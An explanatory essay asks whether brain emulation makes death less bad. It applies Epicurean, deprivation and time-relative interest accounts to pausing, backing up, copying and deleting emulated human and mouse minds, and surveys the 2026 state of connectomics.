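# Reversibility and the harm of death: does brain emulation make ending a mind less bad?

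## Why death is bad and what a brain emulation is

Most people count death among the worst things that can happen to them. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether it harms the person who dies and, if so, what the harm is. The same question arises for whole brain emulations, which are hypothetical computer models of particular brains, detailed enough to reproduce the workings of the mind when run. Because an emulation is software, somebody could stop, store, copy, restart or erase it, and each of these resembles death in some ways but not in others.

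When humans die, the different parts of death nearly always happen together, so there has been little practical need to ask which of them makes death bad. Emulations would create that need, because an emulated mind could stop and later carry on from where it left off. Whether this would be bad for the mind depends on what makes death bad and on what exactly happens to an emulation when someone saves, restores or deletes it.

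### From a brain to a running emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole brain emulation*, drew up a roadmap for the technology after a workshop in 2007. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher with a background in computational neuroscience, examined its ethics in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). In his definition, which *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes, researchers scan the structure of a particular brain in detail, build a software model of its physiology and run the model, which should have "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain".

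*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that matches them by reproducing the processes that cause them, at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just as the diarist did, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

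To emulate a brain, researchers would first record the activity of its neurons with electrodes or microscopes while it is still alive, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how the cells behave. After death, technicians would chemically fix the brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. Software would then trace the neurons from one section to the next, and people would correct its mistakes. Scanning a brain this way is called destructive scanning because it destroys the brain.

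Modellers turn the record into equations. They may treat each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or they may model the ion channels in its membrane. They adjust the unknown quantities until the model reproduces the activity recorded earlier. Finally, they run the model connected to a simulated or robotic body, which gives it sensory input and something to move.

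At every moment, a running emulation has a complete state, which is all the data the computer needs to work out the next moment. An operator can pause the emulation by stopping it and saving its exact state, then resume it later from that state. She can also keep an earlier state as a backup. If she loses the later state, she can restore the emulation from the backup, but without anything it experienced in between. She can make a copy by starting a second emulation from the same saved state, and the two share every memory until different experiences make them diverge. She can also delete a state, whether or not other copies or backups remain.

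When a mind stops, the stop is irreversible if nobody can undo it and permanent if nobody ever will. Ordinary speech treats the two words as equivalent, and for biological death the distinction hardly matters. It matters more for emulations, because a saved emulation that sits intact in an archive and is never restarted has stopped permanently but not irreversibly.

### The state of the technology in 2026

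Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, complete wiring diagrams at the resolution of single synapses existed only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped that finely was about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of the entire central nervous system of a male fruit fly in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe it in *A connectomics milestone* as the largest brain map to date. It covers 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*; a human brain has about 86 billion. The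 reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

Working brain simulations lag behind brain maps, and announcements about them need careful reading. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, claimed to have "uploaded" a fly brain and showed it controlling a virtual fly. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a preprint called *The digital sphinx* showed a network based on a worm's wiring doing much the same with a fly's body. If training can make such a network walk a fly's body, a walking virtual fly is poor evidence that anyone has reproduced a fly's brain. A reviewer of the preprint called the company's uploading claim deceptive. The simulated mouse cortex in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s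 Wildly Realistic* has nearly ten million neurons and is a serious piece of computing, but it was built from databases of cell types and connections, not from a scan of an individual mouse. The "digital twin" in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) will be an AI model trained on imaging from roughly 100 people, not a reconstruction of any particular person's brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is more optimistic and predicts the first human brain on a computer within the next few decades.

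Philosophers disagree about whether a brain emulation would be conscious. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be, because they think consciousness depends on the right computation and not on the material that carries it out. They reject the views of John Searle and Ned Block, among others. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said he didn't expect agreement or an easy proof, and recommended erring on the side of caution. If emulations are not conscious, deleting one deprives nobody of anything, and the question of how bad its death is does not arise. This report therefore assumes from here on that emulations are conscious and that their lives can go well or badly for them.

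### Five things that happen in a death

In the same interview Sandberg remarked that death is "usually bad for several connected reasons". He mentioned suffering, which a death might involve, and the irreversible stopping of experience and identity, which it always is. A slightly finer division, with the body added, gives five features:

1. suffering while dying, which includes fear as well as pain;
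2. the end of experience;
3. the destruction of the body;
4. the loss or change of identity, meaning the memories, character and attachments that made someone the person she was;
5. the end of existence, after which there is no such individual any more.

In biology, some of these features already occur without the others. People can die in their sleep without suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), last revised in July 2026, describes patients whose cerebrum has died but whose brainstem still works, so the human animal is alive but the mind is gone. Severe dementia can destroy much of a person's psychology and still leave a mind. An amoeba that splits in two arguably stops existing, though none of its vital activities has ceased. The philosopher Fred Feldman disputes the fifth feature even in ordinary deaths, because he holds that a person can continue to exist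 for a while as a corpse.

These cases are unusual or contested, but for an emulation such separations would be routine. Sandberg spoke of "partial deaths", in which an emulation loses only its memories since the last backup. So it matters a good deal which of the five features make death bad, and the oldest argument on the subject implies that four of them do not.

### Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us

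The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) thought that fear of death rests on a mistake. In his *Letter to Menoeceus* he wrote that "everything good and bad lies in sensation", and that we and our deaths never meet: while we exist, death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. The letter is brief and leaves steps out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the reasoning along these lines:

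1. Pleasant experiences are the only things good in themselves for a person, and painful experiences the only things bad in themselves.
2. So a thing can be good or bad in itself for her only if it is an experience.
3. Her death is not an experience.
4. So her death is not good or bad in itself for her.
5. A thing can be good or bad for her through its effects only if it makes her have things that are good or bad in themselves.
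6. Her death does not make her have any experiences.
7. So her death is not good or bad for her through its effects.
8. A thing is good or bad for her only if it is so in itself or through its effects.
9. So her death is neither good nor bad for her.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise. A painful process of dying makes a person have experiences, so the sixth premise is plausible only if "death" means being dead. Epicurus can easily accept this restriction. He can say that suffering while dying is bad, and that someone who sleeps through her own dying loses nothing that matters.

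One way to resist the argument is to deny its first premise. Many philosophers think that things other than experiences can be good for us. Suppose a father wants his daughter to be happy. She is happy, but she has moved so far away that he'll never hear from her again. If it is good for us to have our desires fulfilled, his life is going better in that respect, although he feels no difference. Things we don't feel could also be bad for us, so death may harm a person by thwarting her desires, even if she never notices.

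I think most readers will find Thomas Nagel's reply in "Death" (1970) more damaging because Nagel grants Epicurus's view of pleasure and pain.

It challenges the fifth premise. An anaesthetic before surgery is good for the patient because it prevents agony, whether or not it brings him any pleasure. The same drug given just before a celebration he had looked forward to is bad for him, though it causes no pain. So something can be good or bad for us because of what it keeps from us, and death keeps more from us than any anaesthetic does.

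### The deprivation account

Nagel, Feldman and others built this reply into a positive theory, the deprivation account, on which death harms a person by the good life it takes from her. The theory compares two whole lives:

**Harm of a death = lifetime value of the life without this death − lifetime value of the life with it**

Suppose a woman dies painlessly at forty and would otherwise have lived to eighty. If all her years are good and each counts as one unit, her life contains 40 units with this death and 80 without it, so the harm is 80 − 40 = 40 units. The years she has already lived appear in both totals and cancel out, so the figure measures only what she loses. Real years are not equally good, and nobody knows how to measure them this exactly, but 40 units is a usable baseline.

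On this account, death is not bad for everyone who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have prospered for 25 years and then suffered for five. If a good year counts as plus one and a bad year as minus one, her death deprives her of 25 − 5 = 20 units. If she would instead have had 25 bad years followed by five good ones, the same death leaves her 20 units better off.

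The words "this death" matter in the formula. Suppose a heart attack kills the forty-year-old, but an undetected cancer would have killed her a year later. The heart attack deprives her of only one unit, because she would not have had the other 39 anyway. The same reasoning explains much of the appeal of the idea that emulation makes death less bad. If somebody stops an emulation and later resumes it, and it still has all the good life it would otherwise have had, the two totals are equal and the harm is zero.

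Epicureans reply by asking when the woman is worse off. Before she dies she has lost nothing yet, and afterwards there is nobody left to be badly off. Some defenders of the deprivation account, including Ben Bradley and Neil Feit, answer that she is worse off during the years she would have enjoyed. But a dead person, like a bag of concrete, does not seem to have a level of welfare at all, not even zero. Feldman avoids this problem by treating the fact that one life contains less good than another as a timeless truth, like the fact that six is less than seven, which needs no date. This makes death seem unlike an infection or a toothache, which make us worse off at particular times, but Feldman's answer is enough for the formula because the formula compares totals.

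A harder problem is deciding which alternative life to compare with the actual one. Suppose you decide to give a friend your winning lottery ticket but die of a stroke before handing it over. Your friend's life goes far worse than it would have gone, yet it sounds wrong to say that your stroke harmed him. Nagel suggested that missing a possible good stops being a misfortune when the possibility is too remote. A biological person's alternative to dying now depends mostly on her health and circumstances, but an emulation's may depend on whether somebody was willing to keep paying for the computer. That makes it much less obvious which future to put into the formula.

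### The time-relative interest account

By the deprivation formula, a newborn who would have had 80 good years loses 80 units by dying, twice as much as the forty-year-old. Many people doubt that death is twice as bad for the newborn, and some doubt that it is even as bad. Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account, which he developed in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), explains why they might be right. On his view, how bad death is for someone depends both on how good the lost future would have been and on how strongly the individual, at the time of death, is psychologically connected to the one who would have lived it. A newborn has no plans for adult life and would remember nothing of its first weeks, so its stake in being a happy fifty-year-old is weak.

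In its simplest form the account multiplies the lost value by the strength of the connection, on a scale from zero to one:

**Harm = value of the lost future × strength of connection to it**

If the forty-year-old's connection is set at 1, the harm of her death is still 40 units. If the newborn's connection is 0.1, the harm of its death is 80 × 0.1 = 8 units. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and there is no agreed way to measure this connection. A fuller version would discount each future year separately, since an adult is also less closely connected to herself at eighty than to herself next week. The baseline instead counts all forty of the adult's remaining years in full.

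Uncomfortably, the discount implies that death does less harm to people with advanced dementia, and that a baby who dies loses rather little. Defenders can reply that the parents' grief is a separate matter, and that killing may be gravely wrong even when it does the victim little harm. Anyone who finds the conclusion about infants unacceptable has good reason to keep the undiscounted formula. The choice between the two formulas matters in practice for emulations, because a bad scan or an old backup could suddenly weaken the connection in an adult mind.

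The three theories treat the five features of death as follows.

| | Suffering while dying | End of experience | Destruction of the body | Loss or change of identity | End of existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epicurus | Counts | Does not count | Counts only through pain | Does not count | Does not count |
| Deprivation account | Counts | Counts for the good experiences lost | Counts only through the good life lost | Counts if the later life is no longer hers, or is a worse one | Counts only through the good life lost |
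| Time-relative interest account | Counts | Counts, less any discount for weak connection | Counts only through the good life lost and any weakening of the connection | Counts by degree, as the connection weakens | Counts only through the good life lost, less any discount |

The last column is surprising because many people feel that ceasing to exist is terrible in itself, apart from any good years they lose, yet none of these theories gives that feeling separate weight. The column for the body is more flexible than it looks. The deprivation account leaves open what makes a life good, so somebody who thinks that having a living body is good in itself can count it among the goods in a life.

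### Rescue and comparison

Emulation and death raise two separate questions, and the first is whether emulation saves a biological person from dying. Suppose the forty-year-old undergoes a destructive scan, and the resulting emulation has forty good years. If the emulation is her, she has kept the 40 units and the harm is zero. If it is somebody new who has her memories, she has lost all 40, and the good years belong to someone else. Live Science compares the procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of "success". Bostrom and Shulman are more hopeful, and think that a person can survive as an emulation, much as a person survives a coma. Sandberg and Bostrom raised the prospect of "digital immortality", provided that someone first deals with the concerns about ethics and identity. The disagreement is over whether she and the emulation are the same person, and knowing how well the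 emulation's life goes will not settle it.

The other question is whether ending an emulation is less bad than ending a biological person. The answer need not depend on whose brain the emulation came from. Even if the emulation is not the woman it was modelled on, it has a future of its own. If it has forty good years ahead and no backup or copy exists, deleting it deprives it of 40 units, the same amount she would lose in an ordinary death. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. On that principle, being made of software does not make an emulation's ending less bad. It could be less bad only because something remains, such as a saved state that someone will restart, or because the emulation is less strongly connected to the future it loses.

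The answers can also differ. Someone could believe that destructive scanning kills everyone who undergoes it, but that being switched off is much less bad for an emulation with a recent backup than a fatal heart attack is for a human.

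## Ending a mind without suffering, and losing the body

Suffering is the part of death that emulation could most easily remove. A computer runs an emulation in steps, each advancing the emulated brain by a fraction of a millisecond. An operator can end the emulation painlessly by letting the current step finish and not starting another. The emulated person can't notice the stop, because noticing it would require a later state that the computer never computes.

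An experience takes much longer than a single step. Suppose each step covers a tenth of a millisecond and the emulated person needs 300 milliseconds to become aware of a doorbell. Hearing the bell then takes 3,000 steps, and if the emulation stops after 1,500, she is only halfway to hearing it. She doesn't hear half a doorbell and then experience darkness, because experiencing darkness would take more steps. Slowing the computer down before the stop would make no difference to what she experiences, provided that her simulated surroundings slow down with her.

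Unlike stopping an emulation, biological dying can be slow and painful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an organism can gradually lose the capacity to keep itself alive, which is why people speak of a process of dying. When someone's heart stops, she usually loses consciousness within about 20 seconds, but her brain cells take minutes to die. If she has cancer or heart failure, weeks of pain and breathlessness may come first. Painless death is not new, though, since a patient whose heart stops under deep general anaesthesia presumably feels nothing. Emulation would make such a death instant and very easy to bring about.

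### Fear, faults and simulated accidents

Stopping a mind painlessly does not prevent dread beforehand. A woman who learns at breakfast that an operator will stop her at noon may have a terrible morning. The operator could keep the time secret, but if she knows that he sometimes stops people without warning, all her mornings may be bad. In *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, Linssen and Lemmens (2016) adopt a psychologist's list of what people dread about death. The list includes physical destruction, but also non-existence, losing control and missing out on things, and a promise of painlessness does little to ease those last three fears.

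Some emulations may also suffer for as long as they run. Early scans might contain errors, and Sandberg told Live Science that we would have a duty to look after the brain-damaged emulations that resulted. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who in 2003 compared the first conscious machines to infants with severe cognitive disabilities. He warned that they would have many deficits, would feel them, and would have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee.

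If nothing but misery lies ahead of such an emulation, the deprivation account implies that stopping it is a kindness. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's stricter view that where it would be wrong to pull the plug on a biological human, it is wrong to do so to the corresponding emulation. He recognizes that this could lead to a large number of emulated "patients" who use up resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. But a doctor can pause an emulated patient, which no hospital can do with a biological one. Pausing him ends the suffering at once and lets her put off deciding whether he should die, since she can resume him if somebody learns to repair the fault.

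Ending an emulated mind without suffering also requires someone outside the simulation to act. If an emulated man falls into a simulated river, and the programmers have modelled his lungs and nerves faithfully, he will feel himself drown. The drowning needn't stop his brain model, because simulated water doesn't affect the computer running it. The programmers have to choose what happens to him next. They could also choose to cut off his pain signals when he goes underwater, but he depends on them to have thought of this beforehand.

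### Pain that nobody remembers

A painful death still matters when an operator can restore the victim from a backup without the memory, because restoring the backup doesn't undo the pain. Live Science describes a volunteer who agrees to a very painful and even lethal experiment on the understanding that a backup will replace him. Suppose the experimenter makes the backup at eight, hurts him from nine until ten, then deletes him and restores the backup. The man who wakes up is healthy and remembers nothing after eight, but somebody was still in agony at half past nine.

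Erasing the memory does some good, because it spares the man nightmares and the dread of a second session. For some victims of torture, such after-effects last for decades. But erasing the memory doesn't make the hour itself any less bad.

Restoring the man doesn't undo the harm of that hour, because somebody went through it. One could object that the restored man didn't, so his life is none the worse for it. But if he and the man who suffered are the same person, his life contains an hour of agony that he can't recall. If they are different people, one of them suffered for an hour and then died, which is no better.

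Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a case that seems to point the other way. A patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he has had his operation. The surgeons operate without anaesthetic and then give a drug that erases the memory. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday, or he will suffer for one hour today. Parfit would much rather it were the ten hours, and most people seem to agree. So we do care less about our own pain once it is over. But the patient can only hope that his pain is over. If a surgeon had asked him a week earlier to choose between ten hours of pain and one, either of which he would forget, he would surely have chosen one. The experimenter with the backup is in that earlier position, because she decides at eight, before any of the pain.

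Doctors have tried something similar. In the early twentieth century they gave many women in labour a mixture of morphine and scopolamine, called "twilight sleep", which blocked the memory of pain better than it blocked the pain. Some women thrashed and screamed but later remembered an easy birth. Few people today would think the pleasant memory made their suffering acceptable.

Emulation would make this far easier to repeat. A researcher could run the painful hour a thousand times from the same backup, restoring a healthy subject with no memory of the pain after each run. She would still have caused a thousand hours of agony, or about six continuous weeks. Some philosophers doubt that exactly identical runs add suffering beyond the first, but she would have little reason to repeat an experiment without varying it.

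### Emulated laboratory mice

Researchers will probably emulate animals, which can't volunteer, before they emulate people. According to Asimov Press' *Raising Welfare for Lab Rodents*, biomedical researchers in the United States and the European Union use about 50 million rodents a year, and emulations might replace many of them. The summary of a talk by Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, describes a perfect computer copy as the ideal laboratory animal, then raises the question of whether an experiment that is too painful for the real animal might be too painful for the copy. io9 reports from another of his talks that making the simulations accurate will probably require more tests on real animals first.

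Sandberg proposes assuming that an emulated animal could have whatever mental properties the original has, and treating it the same way as the original unless there is evidence against this. In *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Ars Technica asked him what would count as such evidence. He said that if the electrical activity in the model looked nothing like a real animal's, the emulation would not be close at all. Activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the emulation was not conscious, but he found that case more worrying. The assumption seems reasonable for mice, because the nerve pathways for pain in mammals are more or less the same as in humans, according to The Hastings Center's *Consider the Mouse*, and a faithful emulation would have to reproduce them.

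Knowing those pathways would also help researchers prevent the pain. An ordinary painkiller spreads through the body, may work only partly and often has side effects. Sandberg's virtual painkiller leaves out the signals that correspond to pain. To do this, a programmer might find the model neurons that carry damage signals from the paw to the brain and set their output to zero.

This won't suit every experiment. A study of arthritis may need a mouse that limps because its leg hurts. It also doesn't deal with fear or boredom, and a bare virtual cage could make a mouse miserable without causing it pain. io9 suggests that researchers may have to build more interesting virtual worlds.

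If regulators accepted Sandberg's proposal, they could start from existing rules. In the United Kingdom, as *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes, every project on living vertebrates needs a licence and an assessment of its harms and benefits, and every researcher needs a personal licence. Researchers must also try to use fewer animals, one of the "Three Rs" of animal research. If forgotten pain counts, a laboratory that put one saved mouse emulation through the same painful test a thousand times would be more honest to report using a thousand animals than one.

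### Whether a mouse is replaceable

The comparison with real mice gives an emulated mouse much less protection against being killed, because laboratories kill mice all the time. ASBMB's *Life in the Lab* describes a shutdown at the University of California, San Francisco, when a laboratory told its staff to kill all but their "most irreplaceable" mice. The writer, who did the rodent surgery there, had learned to give mice a dignified death but found it hard to see any dignity in the rows of empty racks, and came away convinced that simulations should replace animals. But if the simulations are good enough to be conscious, somebody will eventually want the computer for something else. The question then is whether any objection remains to stopping an emulated mouse between two steps of the simulation, after a pleasant life without pain.

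On the deprivation account, death harms a mouse by depriving it of the good life it would otherwise have had. A biological mouse with 18 good months left loses those months. An emulated mouse need not age, so if the laboratory would otherwise have run it for ten happy years, it loses 120 good months.

Both figures shrink on the time-relative interest account, because a mouse presumably has few memories or intentions to connect it to its own future. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the strength of this connection halves every month. The first lost month then counts for a half, the next for a quarter, and so on:

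**½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … ≈ 1 good month**

The sum hardly grows after the first six months, so the biological mouse and the emulated one each lose about one good month. Even a mouse that could have run forever would lose no more than that. The loss would be larger if the connection declined more slowly, but it would still be limited as long as the connection kept shrinking by the same proportion.

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer thinks that another animal's life can sometimes make up for even this loss. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he argued that animals without self-awareness are replaceable. Killing one need not be wrong if it has had a pleasant life, dies painlessly and leaves no distressed companions, and if its death makes room for another animal that will live just as pleasantly and would not otherwise have existed. The world then contains as much happiness as before, and the killing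 thwarts no wishes about the future because the animal had none. Singer exempts self-aware beings because they do have such wishes, though it is hard to know whether a mouse does.

Tom Regan objected in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that this view treats animals like cups, which matter only for the pleasure they hold. If the mouse itself matters, creating another happy mouse does nothing for it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, reviewing Singer's book, attacked the exemption for self-aware beings. He asked why, if a new mouse's happiness can make up for a dead one's, a new person's satisfied wishes can't make up for a dead person's thwarted ones. Singer answered that a thwarted wish is like an unpaid debt, which can't be settled by taking out another debt and repaying that one. This answer keeps people from being replaceable, but it also makes having a child look like taking on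 a debt that one can at best repay.

In *Killing Happy Animals* (2013), Tatjana Višak argues that the second mouse gains nothing by coming into existence. A mouse that nobody creates isn't missing out, so creating it is not a benefit to set against the killing. Singer's defenders can reply that a happy life makes the world better whether or not it benefits the one who lives it. The two accounts of death's harm cover how much the first mouse lost, but not whether a second mouse can make up for it. That depends on whether happiness is worth adding to the world for its own sake, which seems to be the real disagreement.

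In practice, emulation weakens the case for killing even if Singer is right. In an animal house, the new mouse may need the old one's cage. On a computer, the laboratory can save the old mouse's state and run the new mouse on the same processor, so it needn't destroy either. If nobody ever resumes the old mouse, it loses as much life as it would have lost by deletion. But suppose there is a one in ten chance that somebody will later resume it and let it live its 18 good months. On the deprivation account, saving it is then worth 1.8 good months to the mouse on average, and requires only some storage. However, if the laboratory would resume the mouse only for more painful tests, the mouse would be better off deleted.

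### What counts as an emulation's body

Killing a biological mouse also ruins its body, but what counts as an emulated mouse's body is less obvious. Linssen and Lemmens point out that a biological body has two functions. It protects the brain and supplies it with oxygen and nutrients, and it connects the brain to the world through senses and muscles. For an emulation, computer hardware serves the first function. A simulated body in a virtual world, or a robot that exchanges signals with the computer by radio, serves the second.

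Losing any of these need not harm the emulation much. Chips are interchangeable, and in a well-designed system a second machine takes over when the first one fails, with little or no effect on the emulation. If a car crushes an emulated woman's robot, she can connect to another. Linssen and Lemmens expect her to adapt quickly, because people already do. Someone steering a telepresence robot, which is little more than a camera and a microphone on wheels, soon feels present where the robot is. When experimenters threaten such a robot, for instance by holding it over a cliff, the operator's skin and brain respond as if her own body were in danger. Because people adopt a new body so easily, the emulated woman may be terrified of losing a robot that she could replace the same day.

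### Why an emulated mind still needs a body

Linssen and Lemmens do not think that an emulation could work without a body. Much of the brain is laid out as maps of the body and the senses, in which neighbouring points on the cortex correspond to neighbouring points on, say, the skin. Researchers have found such maps in the hippocampus and in frontal areas involved in higher thought, as well as in the areas for touch and movement. The cerebellum, long known for its role in motor skills, also contributes to language and emotion. So a programmer could not cleanly separate the bodily parts of a brain from the thinking parts. Linssen and Lemmens also draw on language, arguing that we understand what it means for stock prices to "go up" because as children we watched water rise in a cup.

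The anatomical evidence is stronger than the evidence from metaphors. Someone who has learned what rising water looks like might still understand rising stock prices without ever seeing water again. People with almost total paralysis can think clearly, though most of them still see, hear and feel. An emulation with no body would have no sensory input, and nobody knows what that would do to a human mind over months or years.

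If Linssen and Lemmens are right, an emulated person always needs a body, and not just any body will do. The human nervous system has circuits for walking but none for slithering or flying, so moving into the body of a snake or a crow might require changes to the brain model itself. They call this possibility speculative. Even a familiar body feels wrong if its signals arrive late. A mouse explores largely with its nose and whiskers, so it might be miserable in a body with poor versions of either.

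A new body could also change the person. In virtual reality experiments that Linssen and Lemmens cite, people adjusted their attitudes and behaviour to fit the look of their avatars. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, argues that a being's body shapes its preferences and values. If so, a drastic change of body could change what counts as a good life for that being. On the view that people are animals, a scanned person lost the body that mattered when the technicians cut up her brain.

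### Replaceable bodies and the fear of death

Linssen and Lemmens doubt that any of this would rid an emulated person of the fear of death. She can replace her robot, but anybody with access to the computer could erase or alter the data that make her who she is. With enough backups, engineers might make complete loss extremely rare. Even then, as the anthropologist Ernest Becker wrote in 1973, an accident that deprived a man of 900 years instead of 90 would be ten times more threatening.

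The deprivation account gives Becker some support. Suppose an emulated woman faces the same risk of final death, *r*, every year, and all her years are equally good. On average she has 1/*r* years left, so death now would cost her about that many:

**Average loss per year = *r* × 1/*r* = 1 good year**

If the risk is 1% a year, she stands to lose about a hundred years of life, and if it is 0.1%, about a thousand. She is much better off with the lower risk because she can expect to live far longer, but her average loss each year is the same in both cases.

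Their other argument is weaker. They think that even a body of her own choosing would limit what an emulated woman could do, and that running into those limits every day would feed her fear of death. She may well hate having a clumsy robot body, but it is a stretch to call that a fear of death. As evidence that such reactions can be studied, they describe an experiment in which researchers promised to make an avatar of each participant and store it in a "digital vault" for future generations. When the participants learned that nobody would store the avatars, they became so angry that the researchers abandoned the study. People evidently care about leaving something behind, but these participants had also just found out that the researchers had lied to them.

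## Pausing a mind, and storing it without restarting it

A paused emulation thinks and feels nothing, and its saved state is a file on a disk. But if an operator resumes it, an emulated person who was paused halfway through a sentence will finish the sentence. It seems wrong to call that person dead during the pause, but they aren't doing anything that would count as being alive.

### Frozen embryos and dried water bears

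Biology has similar cases. Fertility clinics store frozen embryos and later thaw them. Water bears, eight-legged animals usually less than half a millimetre long, can survive for years while dried out. In *When do things die?*, the philosopher Cody Gilmore describes experiments from the early 1950s in which Paul Becquerel cooled dried water bears to within a twentieth of a degree of absolute zero and revived them about two hours later.

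In Paris in the late 1850s, the learned societies and newspapers split between "resurrectionists", who thought life in such an animal had stopped, and "anti-resurrectionists", who thought it had only slowed down. The biologists David Keilin and James Clegg later sided with the resurrectionists. Clegg reasoned that a thoroughly dried water bear has too little water left to coat the proteins in its cells, and that metabolism is impossible without that coating.

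Gilmore argues that the animal is then neither alive nor dead. It isn't dead, because its organs and cells are intact and it needs only warmth and water, not repairs. It isn't alive either, because it doesn't move, grow, feed or mend itself. DeGrazia (2021), in *Notes to The Definition of Death*, takes a similar view of frozen human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead counts a frozen embryo as alive because it is "viable", meaning that it has the capacity for the activities that sustain life. The embryo is not "vital", because it isn't using that capacity.

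This is mostly a disagreement about the word "alive", since both sides agree that the embryo and the water bear are not dead. Neither usage fits emulations, because both refer to biological activities, such as molecules taking in new material and rebuilding themselves, which even a running emulation doesn't do. To ask whether an emulation is alive, we have to replace these activities with conscious thought. A paused emulation then looks much like a dried water bear, because its thinking has stopped but nothing is broken, and it needs only a processor to start again.

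Gershenson (2018), in *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, suggests that if life is computation, death is the end of the computing process, and adds "halting?" in brackets. The question mark is sensible, because a computation can stop and resume. A computer could run ten emulations by computing one step of each in turn. Each would be stopped for nine-tenths of the time without noticing. If each step covers a tenth of a millisecond and the emulations run at normal speed, each stops ten thousand times a second, and it would be absurd to say that it dies that often.

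### Reviving and bringing back

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes reviving a creature from bringing it back from the dead. Thawing a frozen embryo revives it, because the embryo never lost its capacity for life. Bringing a creature back from the dead means restoring a capacity that it had lost. An imaginary machine, the Disassembler-Reassembler, does this by chopping a person into small cubes or even single atoms, storing them and later putting them back exactly as they were. According to the entry, she would not be alive, or even exist, while her atoms were in storage. If the machine gave her back her life, it would be bringing her back from the dead.

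A saved emulation can resemble either case. Stopping the processor and leaving everything in the computer's memory is close to freezing an embryo. But if the operator compresses the saved state, splits it across ten disks and ships them to three countries, the emulation is in pieces, like the person in the machine, and somebody has to put it back together before it can think.

In *The Terminus of the Self* (1994), written for people interested in freezing the dead for later revival, Max More proposed the word "inactivate" for someone who survives only as stored information. He thought such a person was further from being alive than a frozen person, who still has a brain, but not dead. He argued, partly on practical grounds, that if we called her dead, we would stop trying to bring her back and would ignore any plans she had made for afterwards. More compared this to disconnecting a comatose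 patient when doctors expect to have a treatment that would wake him.

That is a good reason to treat her carefully, but it doesn't show that she isn't dead. His car example is more helpful. A car with a loose wire won't start, but in a reasonable sense it can still do 110 miles an hour, because somebody only has to reconnect the wire. Joining ten parts of a file is a repair of about the same difficulty.

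The arrangement of the disks does not affect how well the woman's life goes. If she is the person who resumes, she finishes her sentence and has the same years ahead of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that if machines could take us apart and rebuild us, the gaps in our existence would not upset us much, though never coming back would.

### What makes a stop irreversible

American states have modelled their legal criteria for death on the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981. Under the Act, a person is dead after "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The British criterion uses "permanent" instead of "irreversible", and requires the "permanent functional death of the brain stem". Someone who undergoes destructive scanning meets the American test once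 technicians have cut up her brain, even if her emulation is running. The emulation has no blood or brain stem, so the Act can't be used to decide when it dies. Lawmakers writing a law for emulations would still have to decide what "irreversible" means, which doctors have found difficult even for human patients.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* describes a patient whose heart has stopped. A machine that pumps and oxygenates blood outside the body could restore his circulation. The doctors may still say that they "cannot" reverse his condition. They might mean that the hospital doesn't own the machine, that using it would be wrong because the patient refused resuscitation, or that he would die soon anyway.

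The choice of meaning affects organ donation. In one common practice, doctors withdraw life support from a dying patient, wait for his heart to stop, and then wait longer, usually five minutes, in case it restarts by itself. They then declare him dead, and surgeons remove his organs. It may still be physically possible to restart his heart, but everyone has agreed not to, so his circulation has stopped permanently but perhaps not irreversibly. Five minutes may not always be long enough. *Death, unity, and the brain* cites cases in which a heart began beating again at least ten minutes after prolonged resuscitation.

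In *The reversibility of death*, the philosopher David Cole argued for dropping irreversibility from the definition of death. He argued that the word is ambiguous, that every plausible reading has unacceptable consequences, and that the ordinary idea of death doesn't include irreversibility anyway. He also criticized recent medical definitions for relying on both a weak reading of "irreversible", on which doctors can easily be certain that a patient is dead, and a strong reading, on which they have no further duty to save him because nobody could.

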